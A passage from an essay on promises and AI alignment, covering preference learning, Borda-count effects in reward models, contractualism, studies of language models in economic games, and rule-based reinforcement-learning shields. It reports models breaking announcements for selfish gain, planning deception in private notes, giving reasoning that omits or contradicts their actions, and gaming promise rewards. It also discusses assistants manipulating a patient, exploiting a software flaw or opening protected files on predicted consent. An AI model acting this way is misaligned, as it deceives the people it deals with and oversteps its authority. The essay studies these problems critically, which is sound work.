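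In *Humanity Compatible*, the philosopher Ava Thomas Wright (2023) objects to this way of treating people, arguing that human rationality involves more than finding efficient ways to satisfy preferences. People can also have substantive reasons to do some things and avoid others, such as breaking an important promise. Kant called the capacity to act out of respect for moral law our "humanity". Wright thinks a machine that learns our objectives should interpret our behaviour as free agents' attempts to act on such reasons.

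In Wright's main example, a patient refuses treatment because she is afraid of the pain, although she knows it would be best for her overall. A preference-satisfying assistant might conclude that she "really" wants the treatment and manipulate her into having it. If she also had a strong preference against manipulation, the assistant would at best treat her like a child who won't take her medicine. A Kantian assistant would first respect her refusal and then help her overcome her fear.

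Russell addresses irrationality more fully than this example suggests. He notes that a machine that assumed people were perfectly rational might conclude that the loser of a chess game wanted to lose, so it needs to understand how people actually think, which could include knowing that fear affects their choices. If the patient's preference against manipulation is strong enough, both assistants will leave her alone. But Russell's assistant does so because interfering would satisfy her preferences less well, whereas on Wright's view her refusal settles the matter. Similarly, Ben's release of Ann is not just evidence that he would be content without her help, because it is up to him whether she has to come.

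Wright asks the machine to recognize motives like Ann's in people, but does not claim that it could share them. On the Kantian view, programmers can make a machine do what is right, but they cannot make it freely choose to do so because it is right.

### Three people, each attached to their own promise

Russell leaves open how a machine should decide when its actions affect several people. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the usual technical argument for adding up utilities is Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose a system has perfectly learned the preferences of Ann and the two strangers, Carl and Dina. Each loses 10 by breaking a promise and 1 for each promise that someone else breaks. The system adds up their losses.

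| | Ann breaks her promise | Ann keeps her promise |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's loss | 10 | 2 |
| Carl's loss | 1 | 11 |
| Dina's loss | 1 | 11 |
| Total | 12 | 24 |

If Ann keeps her promise, Carl and Dina break theirs, and each loses 10 for their own breach and 1 for the other's. The total loss is lower if Ann breaks her promise, even though she ranks keeping it first.

Each breach adds 12 to the total, 10 for the promiser and 1 for each of the other two people, no matter who commits it. Minimizing the total therefore means minimizing the number of broken promises. Each person prioritizes their own promises, but when the system adds up their losses, it turns these agent-relative concerns into a single agent-neutral one. Unlike Diamond's objection about the kidney, this problem arises even when nothing depends on chance.

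Giving Ann's losses more weight doesn't help because, as before, no single set of weights can favour everyone's own promise. Counting the promisees' losses makes the total favour the strangers even more, because two disappointed friends lose more than Ben does alone.

The total may rank the outcomes correctly. Suikkanen's impartial spectator would also prefer one broken promise to two. But it doesn't follow that Ann should break her promise, or that an assistant should break it on her behalf.

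Suppose Ann has reserved the taxi, and her assistant can confirm or cancel the booking. If the assistant minimizes total loss, it cancels, and Ann can complain that it made a decision that was hers. If it cancels without telling her, she may not have broken her promise, so the loss of 10 may not apply. If it follows her own ranking, it confirms the booking, which seems right.

However, Ann's ranking can also make the assistant act wrongly. Suppose Carl and Dina booked the taxi first, and the assistant could cancel their booking through a flaw in the taxi company's software. Ann would still lose 2 if she took the taxi and left its rightful passengers behind, and 10 if she stayed behind herself, so a ranking that counts only breaches favours stealing the booking. One could add a penalty for theft, but if Carl and Dina have assistants of their own, all three assistants also need a rule for who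 gets the taxi, such as whoever booked first. The taxi company, by contrast, has promised Ben nothing, so if nobody has booked, it may reasonably prefer to carry two passengers rather than one. The right way to use everyone's preferences thus depends partly on whom the system works for.

### Whose business is it?

One could try to protect Ann by giving each person the final say over certain matters. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that even a very limited guarantee of this kind can conflict with the Pareto principle. His example involves a prude, a libertine and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine read it. The libertine most wants the prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

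1. If the choice is between the libertine reading the book and nobody reading it, the libertine should decide. So his reading it is better than nobody's reading it.
2. If the choice is between the prude reading the book and nobody reading it, the prude should decide. So nobody's reading it is better than his reading it.
3. Both would rather that the prude read it than the libertine. So by the Pareto principle, the prude's reading it is better than the libertine's.

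Sen proved that no method of ranking social outcomes can work for all possible preferences, satisfy the Pareto principle, and give at least two people the final say over one choice each. For some preferences, these requirements make each option worse than another, so none is best. This *liberal paradox* matters for pooled objectives because the Pareto principle is one of Harsanyi's premises.

One response is to ignore people's preferences about other people's business. That removes the conflict over the book, but it doesn't help Ann. If only a person's own breach counts, breaking Ann's promise subtracts 10 from the total and keeping it subtracts 20, so breaking it still gives the higher total. Robert Nozick responded by keeping rights out of the ranking. In his view, people settle some features of the world by exercising their rights, and a social ranking applies only to the possibilities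 that remain. Ann could decide whether to use the taxi she had booked, and a pooled ranking could determine where the taxi should go next. This protects her decision, but the ranking no longer settles everything.

### Counting comparisons

Developers usually fit one reward model to the combined choices of many *annotators*, the people who compare answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this amounts to a voting rule called the *Borda count*, which ranks answers by how often, on average, people prefer them to the alternatives, rather than by the sum of people's utilities. The proof assumes unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible reward model, and an equal chance of comparing any two answers.

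With only two options, the rule gives the same result as a majority vote. Carl and Dina prefer that Ann break her promise, so that option wins by two to one. The strength of Ann's preference makes no difference. If her own breach counted as a loss of 30 to her instead of 10, the total loss would be 32 for breaking the promise and 24 for keeping it. Adding up losses would then favour keeping it, but the vote would still be two to one for breaking it.

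Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for students from low-income families. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and each loses 1 unit of utility from seeing the information, while each of the other 20% gains 10. On average, showing it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to say less about the grants.

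With three or more answers, even a majority can lose. Suppose five annotators compare these pieces of advice for Ann:

- keep the taxi;
- give it up and phone Ben;
- give it up without telling Ben.

Three annotators rank them in that order. The other two think two promises matter more than one, so they put phoning Ben first, not telling him second, and keeping the taxi last. Keeping the taxi beats each of the other answers by three votes to two, so it wins 60% of its comparisons. Phoning Ben wins 40% against keeping the taxi and 100% against not telling him, so it averages 70% and gets the highest score. Keeping the taxi would have won if the developers had left out the worst answer, not telling him, which nobody put first.

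Annotators who understand this have a reason to lie. If the three who favour keeping the taxi pretend that phoning Ben is the worst option, its average falls to 40% and keeping the taxi wins with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback inherits this known weakness of the Borda count. Adding up reported utilities has a similar weakness, since Ann could keep the taxi by claiming that her breach would lower her utility by 30.

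Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average utilities from comparisons alone, because comparisons don't show how much each person cares. The Borda count sometimes agrees with average utility, for example when people's disagreements vary in the same way for every answer. It also gives less weight to extreme preferences, which can be an advantage because a system that catered to the most extreme ones might be dangerous.

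*Hidden context* is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's data. In the taxi case, the hidden context is whose promise is at stake. When a developer asks Ann, Carl and Dina which outcome they prefer, they split two to one and so seem to disagree. If the developer instead asked each of them, "Should you keep your promise even though two others will then break theirs?", all three would say yes. Comparing outcomes hides their agreement about what a promiser should do.

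Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should estimate a range of scores for each answer, which is wide when hidden context matters. They tested this on data in which some comparisons rewarded helpfulness and others harmlessness. Given prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. A version of their model set to avoid answers with very low possible scores preferred it 13% of the time. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. A wide range is a useful warning, but for Ann's taxi ride it would show only that people disagreed. Someone would still have to find out that each person was giving priority to their own promises.

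### Norms for a role

Asking what a promiser should do, instead of which outcome people prefer, fits the wider proposal in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' paper. They criticize four theses, which they together call *preferentism*:

1. People act roughly as if they were maximizing the satisfaction of preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
2. To be rational is to maximize expected utility, and designers should hold AI systems to that standard.
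3. A system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. A system that serves several people should do the same for their combined preferences.

Against the first two, they argue that people sometimes find options too different to compare, and that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. They reject the third partly because people's preferences change, and a system could make its task easier by changing them. Against the fourth, they argue that the preferences developers collect may not measure what matters. For example, most users might enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories. That is relevant to how much pleasure it would give, but it doesn't determine whether the copyright holders should have a veto.

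Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each system with norms suited to its role rather than with preferences, so a general-purpose assistant and a taxi company's system would have different norms. The general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant, which admits that it may not know what users want, leaves hard choices to them, respects the values behind their requests and does not harm others on their behalf. It would confirm Ann's booking, refuse to steal Carl and Dina's booking, and ask Ann before cancelling anything.

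They also argue that developers already do something like this without describing it that way. Annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would enjoy it. Their judgments are evidence about a standard, so there is no reason to give every judgment equal weight. For instance, if most annotators fail to notice an anti-Semitic trope, it may be better to rely on the judgment of the people the trope affects.

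A preference theorist can answer that people also have preferences about procedures. Ann may want to make her own decisions, and Carl and Dina may want her to make them too. Suppose each of the three loses 5 if a system overrules Ann about her own promise. The total loss from overruling her is then 12 + 3 × 5 = 27, compared with 24 from letting her keep the promise, so letting her decide now produces the smaller loss. Wright's patient could likewise strongly prefer not to be manipulated. In principle, a detailed enough description of what people want can include respect for their decisions.

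This reply has the merit of also explaining why one might overrule Ann in an emergency. With three strangers instead of two, the total loss would be 33 if she were overruled and 39 if she were allowed to decide. Ross would agree that preventing enough broken promises justifies breaking one, though he might require a larger number. But the reply makes Ann's right to decide depend on how strongly people happen to feel about it. If Carl and Dina stopped caring, overruling her would produce the smaller loss, even though nothing had changed between her and Ben. A comparison-based reward model would also fail to capture how strong these feelings are.

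### Agreements, real and imagined

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that the people affected should agree on the norms for each role, a view they call *contractualist* in a broad sense. They argue that people with different values can agree on rules for a self-driving car or an assistant more easily than on a single scale for ranking every outcome.

Real negotiations are slow, so Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems approximate the agreements people would reach under ideal conditions, using more or less effort as the case requires. They suggest scoring an agreement by multiplying together each person's gain over what they would have if nobody cooperated. This *Nash product* favours agreements that benefit everyone. If one agreement gives two people gains of 6 and 1 and another gives them 3 each, the first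 has the higher sum (7 against 6), but the second has the higher product (9 against 6).

Suppose that, without an agreement, the taxi driver gets tired of the argument and leaves. Giving the taxi to Ann then brings the strangers no gain, and giving it to them brings her none, so the product of their gains is 0 either way. A better agreement might be for the strangers to take the taxi and pay for a van to take Ann to Ben an hour later, if Ben agreed to wait. The bargain has to include Ben because only he can release Ann from her promise to come on time.

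When people cannot negotiate directly, a system could simulate their negotiation, estimate what would happen if everyone followed a certain rule, or apply a rule people have already agreed on. Levine and colleagues suggest choosing the method whose expected mutual benefit most exceeds the effort it requires. An established rule is enough for ordinary cases, while simulating a negotiation is worth the effort in unusual cases with high stakes.

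A test of the idea prompted four language models to reason in different ways about 240 cases that an AI agent might encounter. In half of them, following a common rule was also the best bargain. In the others, everyone would benefit if the agent broke the rule, for example by opening a protected file that belonged to a colleague it could not contact. Models prompted to rely on rules did well on the first kind of case and poorly on the second. Models prompted to simulate bargaining were almost always correct but produced the most text. Models prompted to choose between the two methods first came in between on both accuracy and amount of text.

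An answer counts as "correct" here if it matches the label that Levine and colleagues wrote using the bargaining ideal. The experiment therefore shows that prompts can make models reason towards that ideal, but it doesn't show that the ideal gives the right answers. In all the hard cases, the answer labelled correct was to break a rule, so a model could do well by finding exceptions too readily. Levine and colleagues say future tests should include a wider range of moral conflicts.

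A model may reason that the owner of the protected file would consent to its being opened, and that the rule against opening it therefore doesn't apply. This reasoning is a particular problem for promises. Ann's assistant might predict that Ben would release her from her promise, and cancel the taxi. But Ann would still be bound by the promise, because Ben hasn't actually released her, and he would be left waiting on the pavement. The assistant should phone Ben if he can be reached. If he can't and the stakes are high, a prediction may be the best guide available, but Ann will still owe him an explanation. Levine and colleagues include real negotiation among their methods and acknowledge that systems will need to know when to use it. For promises, that depends on who holds the claim as well as on how much effort a phone call takes.

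Agreed norms also depend on who takes part and on what terms. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) cites a study in which people from historically disadvantaged groups in the United States proposed rules that differed from the developers' own. Li argues that developers should involve such communities, but warns that this could increase existing inequalities because some groups are much better equipped to organize discussions and make their views known. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people may fail to agree, but reply that people can often use separate systems with different norms, and that a single scale for everyone's preferences would be even harder to agree on. Separate systems don't settle disagreements over something people have to share, such as the only available taxi.

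Agreement does not necessarily protect Ann's promise either. Suppose Ann, Carl and Dina choose a rule before they know which of them will be in her position, with an equal chance for each. Each has an expected loss of 12 ÷ 3 = 4 if the person in that position must give up the taxi, and 24 ÷ 3 = 8 if that person may keep it. All three would choose the rule that minimizes broken promises, and their promisees would probably agree, since fewer of them would be let down.

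A contractualist who follows Scanlon need not accept this result, because Scanlon judges a principle by whether anyone could reasonably reject it, not by whether it offers the best odds. Ben could object that Ann gave her word to him, whereas the strangers' friends have no such claim on her. Another reply is that a real agreement would change what people promise. If everyone knew the rule, "I'll come on Saturday" would mean "I'll come unless two other people need the taxi for their promises", and Ann would not break her word by giving up the taxi. But Ben never heard of any such condition, and an agreement he would have made but didn't cannot add one to Ann's promise.

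## What do artificial agents do with promises, and do built-in rules help?

Researchers can also observe what existing systems do when they can gain by going back on what they said. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put nine language models through six games from economics in which each player publicly announces an action and then privately chooses one. In one game, several people share a lake and each may catch up to five fish. If the total catch exceeds three fish per person, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. The researchers gave the model the rules, its own announcement and the other players' announcements, then asked for its actual choice and a brief reason. The model's choice differed from its announcement in 56.6% of situations, averaged over all games, models and group sizes (three, four and five players).

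Shi and colleagues assigned these announcements to the models so that every model would face the same situations. They argue that a model that departs from an assigned announcement would probably also depart from one it made itself. That may be true, but being told that you have made a promise does not mean you have made one. If Owens and Shiffrin are right about promises, nobody in these games had acquired any authority over what the model did. The prompt also told each model to maximize its own payout and did not say whether announcements were binding. The results therefore show how much an announcement counts against an explicit instruction to earn more.

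### Breaches that nobody would mind

Shi and colleagues sort departures from an announcement by their effects, assuming the other players do what they announced. The last column of the table shows how often the models made each kind when the situation allowed it.

| Kind of departure | Player's own payoff | Result for the group | Opportunities taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | No worse | 72.9% |
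| Selfish | Rises | Worse | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Does not rise | Better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Does not rise | No better | 19.3% |

Suppose the model is fishing with two others. It has announced a catch of 2, and each of the others has announced 4. If everyone catches what they announced, the total is 10 and the lake collapses. If the model catches 1 instead, the total is 9 and the lake does not collapse. This counts as a broken announcement, but the others would hardly complain. A utilitarian would catch 1, and so would most people who take promises seriously, since they could assume the others would release them from the promise. The figure of 56.6% includes many departures like this one.

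Selfish departures are better evidence. In the public goods game, each player has 5 tokens and decides how many to put into a pool, which the experimenters multiply by 1.5 and divide equally. With five players, each token in the pool returns 0.3 to everyone, including the contributor. If a player announces 5 and contributes nothing, she gains 3.5 and the other four lose 6 in total. A player who cared only about her own payoff would contribute nothing, and one who wanted the largest total would contribute all 5, whatever they had announced. Only a player who cared about keeping her word would base her contribution on what she had announced.

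GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B selfishly went back on their announcements in 83% of public goods situations. That is practically every situation where they could gain by it, because a player who has announced 0 cannot selfishly go back on it, and the other five of the six possible announcements make up 83% of the situations.

The next table gives each model's overall rate, its rate in the five-player public goods game, and the share of its departures in which its stated reasoning omitted the announcement.

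| Model | All games | Public goods | Announcement not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.7% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% | 83% | 45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.9% | 36% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6% | 48% | 26% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6% | 83% | 19% |
| GPT-5-nano | 55.5% | 51% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54.0% | 21% | 47% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% | 0% | 59% |

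Other results cast doubt on Qwen3-30B's apparent tendency to keep promises more than the other models. In the El Farol game, a player who goes to a bar gains 10 if fewer than half the players go and loses 5 otherwise. With three players, Qwen3-30B departed from its announcement in every situation, and in half of them the change helped neither itself nor the group. Its answers were also erratic. When given the same prompt five times, it made the same choice every time in only 22% of situations, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

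Most of these models already have successors, so the rates describe only one generation. They also depend on the game at least as much as on the model. DeepSeek-v3.2 departed from 21% of its announcements in the five-player public goods game and 80% in the Diner's Dilemma, where people split a restaurant bill.

### Reasons that leave out the promise

Shi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, rate the reasoning behind 20,428 departures. The reasoning did not mention the announcement in 49.6% of them and used words such as "lie" or "break promise" in only 4.7%. Another 11.5% received the highest rating because their reasoning treated the announcement strategically, for example by noting that the choice was private or that other players might not do as they said.

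When Ann misses dinner to save a child, her promise is still a reason against missing it. We might expect a model that gave its announcement any weight in its own right to mention it when deciding to do something else, but about half the time these models did not. This evidence is limited because the prompt asked for brief reasoning, some developers filter the reasoning users can see, and a written explanation need not describe how a model reached its answer. In one case, Qwen3-30B announced that it would catch no fish, then reasoned that catching more "would violate my promise" and that 0 was the best choice, but its recorded catch was 5.

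Mentioning the announcement was not associated with keeping to it either. Qwen3-235B mentioned it in about four-fifths of its departures and GPT-5-nano in less than a fifth, yet the two models departed from it at almost the same overall rate.

### Letting the models choose their own words

In a second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models made their own announcements. Five copies of one model played ten rounds of a game together. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its action. Afterwards it rated how much it trusted each of the others, and these ratings appeared in its next prompt. The table shows the percentage of announcements the agents broke.

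| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7 | 26.7 | 98.4 |
| El Farol | 49.3 | 36.6 | 98.6 |
| Fishing | 74.2 | 53.8 | 10.1 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2 | 61.9 | 65.7 |
| Public goods | 25.5 | 19.8 | 87.6 |
| Weakest link | 15.3 | 0.0 | 25.0 |

The two highest figures in the first row come from opposite kinds of conduct. In the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a bill equally, and each chooses a cheap dish or an expensive one, which adds slightly more to the bill than to the diner's enjoyment. Each diner ends up with 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one, but a diner who alone orders the expensive dish gets 6.8. The GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, while the Llama agents did the reverse and ended up with almost 3 each. None of the Llama agents had a complaint,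 but they still rated one another's trustworthiness barely above 1 out of 5, because the scale measured whether players did what they said.

A low rate of broken promises can be equally misleading, because agents can become more honest without becoming more cooperative. In the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, every Claude agent announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. In the second round they broke only 6% of their announcements, and the rate stayed below 30% after that. Their average payoff remained at 2 throughout, which means they were still ordering the expensive dish but now usually said so. Similarly, an agent rewarded for keeping promises can collect the reward by promising only what it was going to do anyway.

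Payoffs also help to interpret the public goods game, where GPT-5.2 and Claude both broke nearly all their announcements in the first round and very few in the last. If every player contributes c tokens, each ends up with 5 + 0.5c. In the last round, the GPT agents averaged 5.03, so they were announcing and contributing almost nothing. The Claude agents averaged 6.07, so they were contributing about 2 tokens each. They broke only 8% of their announcements in that round, so they mostly did what they had said, even though each token they contributed reduced their own payoff by 0.7.

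This is the closest either study comes to promise-keeping that requires a sacrifice, but a concern for reputation would explain it just as well. Trust ratings carried over from round to round, and the prompts did not say when the game would end, so an agent could expect to gain later by being reliable now. Separating the two motives would require a case like Ross's promise between two dying men, where keeping one's word cannot bring any later reward. The Claude agents' perfect record in the weakest link game does not separate them either. Each player there receives three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice her own, so once everyone has announced the maximum effort and means it, nobody can gain by doing less.

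In the Diner's Dilemma, more than 90% of the breaches by GPT-5.2 and Llama followed a private plan the agent had written before announcing anything. When GPT-5.2 announced the cheap dish, it was therefore usually making a promise it did not intend to keep. However, the instructions may have encouraged this, because they asked each agent separately what it planned to do and what it would say.

Shi and colleagues also had different models play together. When one Llama agent played the Diner's Dilemma with four Claude agents and announced first, it earned 0.02 a round while they averaged 2.62. With four GPT agents, it earned 0.82 and they averaged 2.37. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treated announcements as commitments, whereas the other models treated them as *cheap talk*, the economists' term for statements that bind nobody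 and have no direct effect on payoffs. This can't be the whole explanation. Llama broke nearly all its own announcements when it played with copies of itself, so at most it treated other players' announcements as commitments. And when two Llama agents played with three GPT agents, the Llama agents earned 2.85 more per round than the GPT agents.

Even so, this kind of mismatch would be a serious problem for agents that have to deal with one another. Ben can rely on Ann's promise because both know what it commits her to. If two systems from different developers interpret the same words differently, one may rely on a commitment that the other's interpretation does not include.

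### Rules that come before rewards

In both studies, the experimenters let the models decide whether an announcement should count. Engineers have also tried to build such considerations into agents. One common method adds a second reward for moral conduct. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) object in *Acting for the Right Reasons* that this requires assigning a number to each action's moral quality and makes the agent's conduct depend on its estimates of which actions will earn the most reward. They propose a reinforcement learning agent that applies moral rules before it considers rewards.

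Their example is a robot that has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. If it walks into someone on the bridge, that person falls into the water and drowns unless the robot pulls them out. Each moral rule links a fact to an obligation, such as "if someone is drowning, rescue them" or "if someone is on the bridge, wait". The robot then decides as follows.

1. It checks which morally relevant facts hold. These facts trigger the corresponding rules.
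2. If no next step is compatible with all the triggered rules, a rule with higher priority defeats one with lower priority. If neither has priority, the robot picks one at random.
3. A filter, which engineers call a *shield*, removes every action that does not fit the remaining obligations.
4. From the actions that are left, the robot chooses the one it expects to earn the most reward.
5. A "moral judge", which may be a person or a program, can tell the robot afterwards what it should have done and why. The robot adds this rule if it doesn't already have it, and ranks it above the rules it acted on.

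This method handles some of the cases that were difficult for a single reward. Suppose an agent has one rule for keeping a dinner promise and another, with higher priority, for saving a drowning child. When both apply, the agent saves the child. The promise rule is defeated but still triggered, which leaves a record of the promise that the total reward of 90 did not. A designer could use that record to make the agent apologize to its friend.

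In the taxi case, a rule about what Ann herself has promised would send her to Ben. The strangers' promises would not trigger the rule, and nobody would have to decide that her breach is ten times as bad as theirs. Her promise to Ben would also be part of a correct explanation of why the agent took the taxi, since the promise is why the filter removed the alternatives. The agent need not be moved by the promise in any other way, and its only other aim is still to earn as much as it can from the remaining actions.

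However, a fixed priority doesn't depend on how many promises are at stake. If keeping a promise outranks helping strangers keep theirs, it does so whether there are two strangers or two hundred. A designer who agrees with Ross that enough broken promises would justify letting Ben down could add a rule that applies when, say, more than ten promises are at stake, but this would bring back the arbitrary number that the rules seemed to avoid.

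A filter also doesn't guarantee that an agent will respect constraints. In the robot's hardest case, someone is drowning and another person is standing on the bridge, in the way. Rescue has priority over waiting here, so the robot may push the second person into the water. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, thinks this reasoning is arguably sound. Anyone who accepts a constraint against endangering one person to save another will disagree. The robot can follow that constraint only if its moral judge has taught it the opposite priority.

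### From a filter to a kept promise

A filter is better suited to bans than to tasks. To stop the robot from pushing anyone off the bridge, the filter only needs to remove that step. To make the robot rescue someone, it must allow only steps that could begin a rescue, and Baum and colleagues assume that the designer supplies a list of these steps for every state. Promises are often tasks without an urgent deadline. If Ann has promised to return a book sometime this year, she can stay at home today and still return it tomorrow, and the same is true every day until December. A filter that checks one step at a time might not make her act until the last moment.

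Dargasz instead uses a filter to prevent the robot from pushing people and a separate neural network to learn how to carry out a rescue. She built a prototype and tested it in simulated bridge worlds, whereas the 2024 paper only described a design. She reports that the robot learned its rules from feedback and acted on the obligations it derived from them, but that the experiments also exposed limitations in the architecture and shortcomings in her implementation. One problem she discusses is that the framework neglects consequences and their probabilities.

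The moral judge in her experiments was a program that followed prewritten rules, so the tests show that a robot can recover rules a programmer already has. They are weaker evidence that it could learn from ordinary people, whose corrections may contradict one another. Baum and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

Even consistent corrections can teach an assistant a rule that is too general. Suppose a judge tells Ann's assistant that it should have broken a lunch appointment to take a sick neighbour to a doctor. The assistant will now rank helping a sick neighbour above keeping a promise. If it later promises to drive Ben to an operation and the neighbour has a cold, it will still put the neighbour first. The judge would have to correct it again, with a more specific rule about serious promises or minor illnesses. Ross also thought that we must weigh duties case by case, but he did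 not expect to turn each judgment into a permanent ranking.

### A limit on the risk of breaking one's word

*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) proposes an approach that allows for risk. Makarova and Abbas imagine a home-care robot that earns more reward the faster it reminds someone to take her medicine, helps her shower and makes her breakfast. The quickest order may conflict with what she and other people consider proper. For example, breakfast usually comes after the shower, and she may want to linger over her coffee. They think it would be difficult to design a reward that balanced all this correctly, so they keep the reward for the robot's mission and add a separate requirement in a logical language, such as "with a probability of at least 85%, avoid the hazard until you reach the goal".

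Their procedure starts with a policy that meets the requirement. It then examines one state at a time, discards any action that would make success too unlikely, and switches to the most rewarding of the remaining actions if this improves the policy. It stops when no single change would help. The final policy meets the requirement, but the procedure may miss a better one that requires changing several actions together.

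Makarova and Abbas tested the procedure on two very small problems, with four and six states, so that they could find the best policy by checking every possibility. The procedure found the best policy in the smaller problem but got stuck on an inferior one in the larger, although occasional random choices sometimes freed it. On the harder of two tasks in the larger problem, at most 42 of 100 runs ended with the best policy. As long as the procedure makes no random choices, getting stuck makes the agent worse at its other work but no worse at observing the requirement, which is the less worrying way to fail when the requirement is a promise.

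A limit on risk also stops the agent from trading its promise for reward, but only once the risk reaches the limit. Suppose Ann's assistant must get her to Ben's with a probability of at least 95%. The train has a 1% chance of failing, and a slightly cheaper bus has a 5% chance. The assistant books the bus because both are permitted and it takes on more risk, up to the limit, whenever doing so brings a little more reward. A conscientious person might accept a 5% risk of letting Ben down if she had no better option, but she would not take it to save a little money.

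The logic behind the requirement also depends on outcomes more than it appears to. In the system that Makarova and Abbas use, an agent ought to bring something about if it would result from the agent's best available action, and the best action is the one with the highest expected value. The robot's duties should therefore come from a second reward function, separate from the one for its mission. But nobody has written this function down. The engineer states the duty and assumes that some reward function would produce it.

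Makarova and Abbas recognize the difficulty. Other researchers have proved that no Markov reward can capture some requirements in a related logic, and Makarova and Abbas suspect that the same is true of their own. If so, the hidden values would have to belong to whole histories. Ranking those histories would require a criterion, and the natural way to state it would be a logical formula like the one the values were supposed to justify. They remark that this circularity seems to make the second reward unnecessary. Critics of consequentializing likewise objected that the weight of 10 on Ann's breach could not explain her duty, because her duty explained the weight. An engineer can avoid the circularity by treating the duty as basic, and Makarova and Abbas mention a logic of obligation that does without utilities.

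### What should the rule be?

A filter that allowed only the announced action would have prevented every selfish departure by the language models in the games. But it would also have forced the fisher who announced a catch of 2 to take both fish and destroy the lake, and the Llama agents to order the expensive dish.

A more lenient rule might forbid an agent from departing from what it said only when this leaves other players worse off than if it had done as it said. That would save the lake and let the Llama agents order cheaply. But it would let Alyssa skip the airline review she promised a fellow passenger, since he will never check and one more review makes no difference. It would also let a survivor ignore a secret deathbed promise. People who think these promises are binding will find the rule too weak.

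The fisher's case differs from Alyssa's because the other fishers would obviously want the model to catch less, whereas Alyssa's fellow passenger asked for the review and has not changed his mind. A good rule would therefore refer to what the promisee has agreed to. It might require an agent to keep its word unless the promisee releases it, to ask the promisee when it can, and to act on a predicted answer only when it cannot ask and keeping its word would do serious harm. The players in these games could not ask for a release after everyone had made an announcement.

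A filter could enforce such a rule if it had accurate information about who had promised what to whom, and who had since been released. In the bridge worlds, the designers label the relevant facts in advance. A language model would have to work them out from conversation, where it can be unclear whether "I'll try to come on Saturday" is a promise or whether "don't worry about it" releases someone from one.
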